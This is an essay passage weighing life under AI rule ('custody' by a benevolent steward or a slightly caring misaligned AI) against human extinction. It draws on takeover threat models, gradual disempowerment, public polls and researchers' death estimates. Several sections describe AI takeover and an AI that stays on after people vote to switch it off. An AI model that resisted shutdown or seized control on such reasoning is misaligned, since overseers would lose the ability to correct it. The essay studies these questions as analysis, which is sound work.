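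LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the procedure would be extremely hard to build, and human values might not converge. If values did not converge, the outcome could depend heavily on how the programmers chose to combine people's wishes. Yudkowsky accepts that this could be true even if the programmers tried hard to be fair.

People might also fail to recognise a good result. Yudkowsky expects that even a very good future would include something that horrified people today, as interracial marriage would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A benevolent AI and a misaligned one could therefore both appal the people they ruled, who might not be able to tell which kind they had.

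### Pictures of life under a good ruler

The best-known picture of benevolent rule by machines is Iain M. Banks's Culture, a society run by AIs called Minds. People there don't use money, and they live in perfect health for about 400 years, then usually choose to die. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends agents to help less advanced civilisations.

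In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that this response fails. The Minds could do the same good works faster and better, so the work does not need people. And a society justified only by rescuing others would lose its justification once nobody needed rescuing. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are meant to be the heroes make little difference. Yudkowsky would prefer people to grow more intelligent at a pace that suits them and decide later which greater minds to create.

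One reader replied that the Culture's people do need the Minds, because ambitious humans have destroyed earlier civilisations and would do so again. Another saw a problem with gradual growth, because among six billion people somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. Preventing this would mean limiting one person's intelligence because others were not ready for it. So the inequality Yudkowsky dislikes could return even if nobody built a machine ruler.

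The physicist Max Tegmark described a wider range of rulers in *Life 3.0* (2017). His "benevolent dictator" divides the world into sectors for different ways of life, such as religious or traditional ones, and lets people move between them. The "gatekeeper" intervenes only to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence, so it resembles the ruler of the self-governing Earth. The "zookeeper", much like the ruler of the managed reserve, keeps some humans alive, and they feel like caged animals.

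The most puzzling case is Tegmark's "protector god", an AI that looks after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists, and they feel in charge of their own lives. It would score well on happiness, but people can't consent to a ruler they don't know exists, or vote to remove it. It would also have to let some preventable disasters happen to stay hidden.

### Could people take the power back?

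In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished AI systems partly by how much they leave to humans. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be very long-range. A benevolent steward and a misaligned AI that had taken over would both be sovereigns.

The line between genies and sovereigns is fine, according to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of that part of the book. A genie sounds safer because people can stop giving it orders, but someone who told it to keep humanity happy forever would never need to give a second command. A genie might also give the person who commands it power over everyone else.

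Either kind of AI could describe its plan and ask for approval first. According to the summary, this safeguard can fail because the future is too large to describe in full and the AI must choose what to mention. An AI that misunderstands what people value won't know which details would upset them, and may leave those out without meaning to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky considers giving the decision to a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI took control. Under his design, the AI would later replace itself or shut down if that was humanity's extrapolated wish. As people grew wiser, their actual votes would count for more, until they could govern themselves directly. He therefore denies that his plan hands humanity's destiny to a god.

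Until then, the AI would interpret what people wanted. If 70% of them voted to switch it off and it predicted that they would bitterly regret doing so, it might stay on, and they could not force it to stop. Yudkowsky's exit therefore depends on what people would want after long reflection, and on the AI's honesty about it. Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would still be a master applies for as long as the AI has this power.

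### Would a caring AI go on caring?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubts that people could keep a superintelligence submissive. He expects any capable AI with goals to try to stay alive and gain more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He expected most AI mothers to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die. At a later event in Toronto, he suggested that a maternal AI could also protect people from AI systems that did not care about them.

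A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can make her get up at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. Hinton is thus proposing benevolent stewardship, which he accepts because he sees no other way to survive. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own plan to hard-wire AI with fixed objectives and guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, those guardrails include empathy and subservience to humans. The two safeguards are very different, since a subservient AI would obey an order to stop caring for someone, while a good mother would refuse. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, rejected the maternal picture and called for AI that preserves human dignity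 and agency, as TechCentral.ie reported in 2026. Her objection is to AI ruling people, so it would apply even if Hinton could guarantee that the AI would love them.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. But an AI would not need a mother's feelings to protect people, as long as it reliably behaved as if it had them. People's security would depend on whether the AI kept behaving that way when caring for them conflicted with its other aims.

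In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) ran tests in a very small simulated world where people sometimes get thirsty and a neural network can either bring them water in time or earn a reward from its own task. A "mother" network teaches this "child" network which actions are acceptable and then leaves. After that, a veto restricts the child to acceptable actions whenever any are available, however large the reward for the others. In tests with water and speech, networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Balogh also proved that if concern for others only scales down the value of a harmful action, a large enough reward can outweigh that concern.

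This supports the idea that training can make care last, but only modestly, because the world has just 27 kinds of situation and the veto itself is protected from change. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto if it could remove it, and Hinton's hope for superintelligence depends on that choice. In November 2025, Hinton answered "Not really" when someone asked whether work on his proposal had begun.

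Even lasting care could also do harm. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, distinguishes caring from catering. Good caregivers help people become able to act for themselves, even if this sometimes means refusing requests. An AI that caters to people drafts their messages, settles their plans and picks the best option for them, until they are out of practice at working out what matters and committing to it. A good steward would therefore have to leave many things for people to do themselves. Rousse adds that ethical care requires accountability and non-domination, and a ruler nobody can remove would not meet those requirements, however well it judged when to help.

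### Is rule by superintelligence avoidable?

In a footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov assumes that if humanity has a lasting future, superintelligence will govern it, whether AI takes over or people succeed in aligning it with their interests. If he is right, the whole comparison changes. He does not argue for this assumption at length, but it is plausible. Over millions of years, somebody would probably build a superintelligence unless something prevented it, and anything able to prevent it everywhere and forever might have to be about as capable. Once a superintelligence existed, weaker minds could decide only what it let them decide.

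If Nesov is right, humans lose decisive power both in the comfortable Earth and in the best lasting future. Losing control therefore cannot by itself make custody a catastrophe. Custody would have to be catastrophic because of some other difference between the two futures, such as how little of the universe humans get or how poorly the AI understands what is good for them.

His premise is open to doubt. Nesov's definition of humanity's future includes everything that develops out of present civilisation, even minds that were never human. People could become superintelligent themselves, as Yudkowsky wants the Culture's citizens to do, and the rulers would then be humanity's descendants rather than its keepers. People who stayed as they were would be just as powerless, but humanity as a whole would still direct its future.

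Someone could also accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because giving power away under conditions is different from losing it. A patient under anaesthetic is as helpless as a drugged kidnap victim, but the patient agreed to the operation, knows its purpose and expects to wake up. On this view, power that people have authorised and can revoke differs in kind from power that an AI has seized, even if the AI makes the same decisions in both cases.

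A vote alone does not authorise an AI steward for long. A century later, most or all of the people living under it might never have voted for it, unless the original voters had been given very long lives. Human constitutions have the same problem, but later generations can amend them. Consent therefore needs to come with some power to revoke it, and that power is the hardest part to keep under a superintelligence.

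How much is the power to revoke worth? Let good rule be worth 1 and seriously mistaken rule be worth b, and let e be the probability that the steward is seriously mistaken. If nobody can remove it, the expected loss is e(1 − b). If people would notice the mistake and restore good rule in a fraction ρ of such cases, the loss falls to

(1 − ρ) × e(1 − b).

With invented values of 10% for e, −2 for b and 90% for ρ, the power to revoke cuts the loss from 0.3 to 0.03. The benefit shrinks as e falls and disappears if the steward is certain to be right. If the power to revoke is treated as insurance, revocable power is safer than permanent power but not different in kind.

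The disagreement is therefore about whether people should give up anything for an off switch they knew they would never have reason to use. Those who say no can accept Nesov's conclusion. Republican theorists like Pettit would say yes, because people without the switch live at another's discretion. They would have to regard rule by even a perfectly aligned sovereign as a serious loss, though perhaps one worth accepting. In practice nobody could know that e was zero, so both sides have good reason to want the switch.

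### Losing control with no takeover

People might never face a choice of ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without any AI seizing it. Duvenaud's point was that states treat people well because they need them, and the paper extends this to economies and cultures. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the need for human work may matter more. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

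AI could remove that dependence through a series of sensible decisions, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that insists on human managers loses business to faster rivals. A government that refuses to automate its army or administration falls behind its neighbours. People turn to AI companions because they are always patient, and machines make more and more of culture for other machines.

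Fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that, like one funded by oil, no longer needs to tax their work. Limits on AI could help, but the more wealth or power people must give up to follow them, the stronger the temptation to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

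They call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better means of making and sharing art but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs.

### Why drift could end in extinction

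Food, housing and clean water take land, energy and materials that AI companies could also use. If those companies can pay more, markets will move resources away from people even if nobody wants them to starve. If these essentials take 10% of people's income, and their price rises by 20% a year while incomes rise by 5%, after 18 years they would cost more than people's whole income. Suppliers might also stop maintaining equipment that only humans need.

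Culture could become more dangerous too. An ideology that killed its followers used to weaken as they died, but AI systems could keep spreading it after they were gone. People who had lost their economic and political influence could no longer correct any of this. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance that a gradual handover will lead to human extinction at 50%. This is his own estimate, and far from a consensus.

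One economic objection is that stronger producers still gain by trading with weaker ones. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* used this to suggest that machines would have a reason to keep humans around. Another replied that the argument leaves out the resources humans use. If the matter and energy that support a person could support another machine, two machines would produce far more than one machine and one person. Trade therefore protects people only while nobody can replace them or take the resources they live on.

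Property protects people better than wages do. Landowners gain when land prices rise, and a small share of a vast AI economy could feed everyone. But property titles have value only if courts and police enforce them, and by then AI systems would be running both. Gradual disempowerment leads to extinction most easily if property rights fail along with wages.

### How long could custody last?

This kind of drift is an unstable form of custody, because AI systems together hold the power but none is responsible for keeping humans alive. A single ruler, or a group of closely cooperating AI systems, could stop the competition and set resources aside for humans. Nesov expects that AI systems competent enough to control their own development would preserve even a slight concern for humans indefinitely. *Gradual Disempowerment* and Nesov could both be right if AI systems compete at first and cooperate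 later. Human survival would then depend on whether they began to cooperate before using up what people needed.

Even a small remaining risk matters over a long future. If custody has a constant probability h of ending in extinction each year, it lasts 1/h years on average. The estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth is based on a billion years. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, custody would last 1,000 years on average and contain about 10¹⁰ lives, a millionth as many. For custody to last a billion years on average, the yearly risk would have to be one in a billion. The risk might fall as the AI grew more secure. Lock-in could make either the AI's concern for humans or its indifference permanent.

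A benevolent steward would have more reason to reduce this risk. It would use a large amount of energy to prevent a danger to humans if necessary, while an AI that cared only slightly about them might not. The difference would be small for protections that took little energy, such as stopping an asteroid, and large whenever human safety competed with something the AI valued more.

### The two rulers compared

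Custody under a benevolent AI differs most clearly from custody under a non-benevolent one in resources. On a linear view of value, that difference outweighs all the others. Security and the AI's idea of the good become more important on a bounded view.

Whether people have consented to an AI's rule depends less on the AI's character than on how it came to power. If a company launched a perfectly benevolent AI sovereign without asking anyone, it would be imposing that AI on eight billion people. A misaligned AI might persuade most of them to vote for it, though agreement won by deception would count for little as consent.

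| Feature | Benevolent stewardship | Custody by an AI that cares only slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources | As much as serves people's good, possibly most of the reachable universe | A tiny fraction, perhaps the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| Consent | Possible, if people choose the steward before it takes power | Unlikely, except through deception or dependence |
| Can people undo it? | Only if its makers build in a way out and the AI honours it | Almost certainly not |
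| Whose idea of the good? | People's own, as the AI interprets it | The AI's, with a little weight on human welfare |
| Security | High, if its care lasts and no rival can overpower it | Fragile, unless the AI's slight concern lasts and protecting people stays cheap |

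## How do the public and experts rank these outcomes?

No one seems to have published a survey on whether people would rather see humanity live under AI rule or die out. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how bad people think extinction would be. Polls about AI mostly cover what people expect or fear, and expert surveys tend to combine extinction and loss of control in a single question.

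### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how most people compare near-extinction with extinction, as part of a series of studies with 2,507 British and American participants. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible.

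Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, that between no deaths and 80% of people dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Each person saw one of five versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In another, they left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, without killing anyone. In a third, people saw the original outcomes with a reminder to think about the long term, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after extinction. In the utopia version, people read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. After the smaller catastrophe,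 it would recover and then reach the same future.

The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. The last column covers 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. This group and the students saw only two versions.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
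|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people thought extinction was bad, including 78% of 183 Americans in a separate study, but few thought it was uniquely bad unless prompted. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilisation results support the first part, because more people noticed the loss of the species when they had fewer human deaths to think about. But the American sterilisation result could be due to chance.

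These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including 44 of the 257 Britons and 34 of the 99 students who saw the basic version. Some of them may have thought it worse for 20% of people to survive such a disaster than for nobody to survive. People who thought so might also prefer extinction to survival on bad terms, so their reasons would be especially useful for judging custody.

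### What does the utopia result imply for custody?

The second question in these experiments closely matches the fraction of value lost that we used to define an existential catastrophe. Let D be the value of the best outcome, B the value of the middle one and E the value of extinction. Someone finds extinction uniquely bad if B − E is greater than D − B, which is the same as

(D − B) / (D − E) < 1/2.

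In the basic version, about three quarters of Britons thought the 80% catastrophe would be at least half as bad as extinction. In the utopia version, about three quarters thought it would be less than half as bad. Replacing the 80% catastrophe with AI custody would show whether people think custody is more or less than half as bad as extinction. Nobody seems to have run that experiment.

The utopia result could support either answer. If people come to see extinction as uniquely bad because it destroys a wonderful future, they may object almost as strongly to a managed reserve, which would destroy the same future. But the description of utopia doesn't specify who is in charge. An AI could give people on the comfortable Earth a very long future without war, crime or depression. Participants who thought mainly of those benefits might rate the comfortable Earth close to utopia and extinction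 far below both. Others might take "every conceivable way" to include self-government, which custody could not provide.

The basic version suggests that many people would mind a bloodless takeover much less than a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity, even if the survivors could rebuild and stay in control.

### What later studies and polls add

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In both countries, about two thirds or slightly more thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, fewer than a tenth thought it would be good, and the rest thought neither.

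The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. A peaceful takeover could avoid the pain and preserve much of the progress. Whether it would protect future generations depends on whether protecting them means keeping them alive or leaving them free. Coleman and colleagues did not compare extinction with disasters that people survive, but they recommend that future research do so.

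Pollsters sometimes ask separately about losing control of AI and being destroyed by it. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports a US poll in which 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. At least 10% therefore thought the first likely but not the second. They may have expected something like custody, but the pollsters did not ask how bad it would be.

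Other polls measure concern. According to Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of 1,509 Americans were concerned about AI dominating humans in the summer of 2025, including 28% who were only "somewhat concerned". Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, describes a study in which 403 Americans rated 16 worries. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Handing more and more control to AI ranked lower, and extinction was not on the list. Even if it had been, the ratings would not have shown which outcome people thought was worse, because people may worry little about an outcome they consider terrible but unlikely.

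*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) came closest to putting both outcomes on one list. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked 2,000 Americans to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. The most popular reasons all involved human extinction, human enfeeblement or the concentration of power. The institute's summary groups these reasons together, so it does not show whether people feared extinction more than enfeeblement.

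People's stated fears are also a poor guide to their priorities. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports that 27% of 3,008 American voters thought in mid-2026 that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, but when another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, just below law and order.

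### One number for two outcomes

Large surveys have asked AI researchers about extinction, but usually in a way that doesn't show what they think of custody. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

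These figures could describe very different expectations. Suppose the loss from custody is a fraction L of the loss from extinction. The expected loss, as a share of the loss from extinction, is then the chance of extinction plus L times the chance of custody. A researcher who answers 5% with only extinction in mind expects a loss of 5%. A researcher who answers 5% with only custody in mind, and thinks L is 0.2, expects a loss of 1%.

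Another problem is that the word "similarly" makes answers depend on respondents' values. Suppose two researchers both expect a 2% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a comfortable Earth under AI rule. One thinks such a life would be nearly as bad as extinction and answers 22%, while the other thinks it would be fairly good and answers 2%. Their answers would look like a disagreement about risk by a factor of 11, even though they make identical forecasts and disagree only about ethics.

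A February 2026 survey of people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", so its results don't separate the two outcomes. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not require the disempowerment to be severe, so even pleasant custody could count.

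Some attendees explained how they had read the question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, so some forms of benevolent stewardship would not count. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even today. The answers came from a narrow group, and one critic complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they already shared a set of ideas.

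*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the combined question from the 2023 survey for the audience of an event at Harvard University. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the survey. This gap does not show that expert opinion had changed, because the audience had chosen to attend and the wording was slightly different.

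For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people died within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of this by 2100. This measure excludes a takeover that killed nobody, even if it left humans powerless forever.

### What four researchers expect

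In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a misaligned AI that took over would have about an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep people alive. He thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that such a weak motive would not be enough, for example because rival AI systems were racing to expand their industries. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough. Some AI systems might care more strongly or not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at only 15%.

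Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AI systems that want to harm people, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%.

He does not think these numbers should change anyone's priorities much, because whether the chance of extinction after a takeover were 10% or 90%, any survivors would still be powerless and the future would probably be much less good.

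This is easiest to accept for someone who cares mainly about the cosmic endowment. For someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive, preventing a takeover that would kill 90% of them saves 3.6 times as many lives as preventing one that would kill 25%. Expert estimates of the chance of a takeover differ by much more than that. But the share of people who would die matters a great deal for other projects, such as making a misaligned AI more likely to spare people. That project could save billions of lives if most people would otherwise die, but very few if the AI would spare them anyway.

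Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a worse outcome for people but largely agrees with Greenblatt about the future as a whole. He replied that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as "something like zoo animals". He expects any weak concern an AI has for humans to become distorted, so that it would probably prefer something other than existing people. He also considers whether an AI might keep copies of people to sell to aliens, but thinks most ways of doing this would involve a step most people would call death. He therefore sees no need to mention such cases when warning the public.

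Another respondent, Levin, expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humans go extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover does happen, he expects about 89% of people to die.

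Levin argues that humans would fight back, so an AI would either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. Once hospitals, armies and power grids failed, people would have little protection left. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison illustrates his idea but is weak evidence for it, because an AI, unlike a plane crash, could choose how many people to spare. His 29% combines extinction with a managed reserve. That makes sense for counting deaths, since nearly everyone dies in both, but not for judging whether the species continues.

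MacAskill is the most optimistic of the four about survival. He was replying to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Hutchinson thinks that people concerned with the very long-term future now pay more attention to other risks from AI. MacAskill wrote that he is more than 50% confident, and perhaps 80% or more, that humans will still exist after 2100 if AI disempowers humanity. He also thinks that people would feel fairly content with the arrangement in most of these scenarios. He sees AI safety as a question of who should guide the future, because he expects AI to settle the stars whether or not humans survive.

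A reader objected that extinction was the most likely result of disempowerment. Hutchinson suggests several reasons for the change of focus, including better prospects for aligning AI and worries about the US government. But she thinks social influences may have contributed, so she is unsure how much the change should affect anyone's views.

None of the four puts a value on custody. Greenblatt and Soares disagree about how many people would die but agree that the future would be far worse than it could have been. MacAskill also cares most about the wider future, although he expects survivors to be happier with their situation than Soares expects.

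### Can we trust these judgments?

Schubert and colleagues suspect that many people who focus on immediate deaths are overlooking future generations, partly because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Yet half of the Britons and 61% of the Americans who received the long-term reminder did not find it uniquely bad. When another group rated whether an extra happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint. Focusing on the victims may therefore be a considered moral view for some people, and a bloodless takeover would seem much less bad to them than a war.

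Specialists' opinions aren't neutral evidence either. People devoted to reducing existential risk overwhelmingly found extinction uniquely bad, but they may have chosen the cause because they already believed this. Similarly, AI safety attracts people who already think losing control of AI would be disastrous.

People also have trouble grasping numbers as large as the death toll of extinction. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Considering the smaller disaster first made the scale of extinction easier to grasp, but it did not lead people to give extinction more priority over issues such as health care and education.

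In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences also left people's priorities unchanged. People struggle to compare one city with the whole world, so we can learn little from their intuitions about how the comfortable Earth compares with 4 billion galaxies.

Films and novels may also shape opinions about custody. In *The Terminator*, machines try to exterminate humanity, and in *The Matrix* they keep people in pods and feed them an illusion. Someone who pictures these worlds may condemn custody because of violence and deception that the comfortable Earth would not involve. Banks's Culture novels could have the opposite effect. Schubert and colleagues mention the argument that people focus on risks with memorable historical examples. AI takeover has none, so people may draw on fiction instead, although nobody seems to have measured how much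 it affects judgments about custody.

Wording probably matters at least as much. "Humanity survives without disease or poverty" and "humanity is permanently disempowered" both accurately describe the comfortable Earth. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the option with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

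Estimates of risk are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which this changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. In their own survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The narrower question should have produced a lower number, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to those outcomes.

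Specialists have added confusing labels of their own. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* classes permanent confinement to Earth as "premature extinction", because people who never leave the planet will die out much sooner than they could have. A comfortable Earth that lasted a billion years would count as a kind of extinction. Participants in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, an online event in 2025, considered whether it was better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" or to improve futures "where we survive". One participant pointed out that "our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would count as survival.

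In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), an account of the research, Schubert himself concludes that lay views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable".

A survey could avoid some of these problems by describing daily life in custody in detail, without words such as "disempowered" or "survives". Respondents could then choose between that life for certain and a gamble in which humanity either directs its own future, with probability p, or dies out painlessly. If someone who isn't averse to risk finds the two equally good when p is 60%, they place custody 60% of the way up from extinction to humanity directing its own future. People who dislike gambling would demand a higher p, which would make custody look better than they think it is. Those who prefer certain extinction to custody would accept the gamble even at p = 0, so the survey would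 need a separate question to measure how much worse they think custody is.
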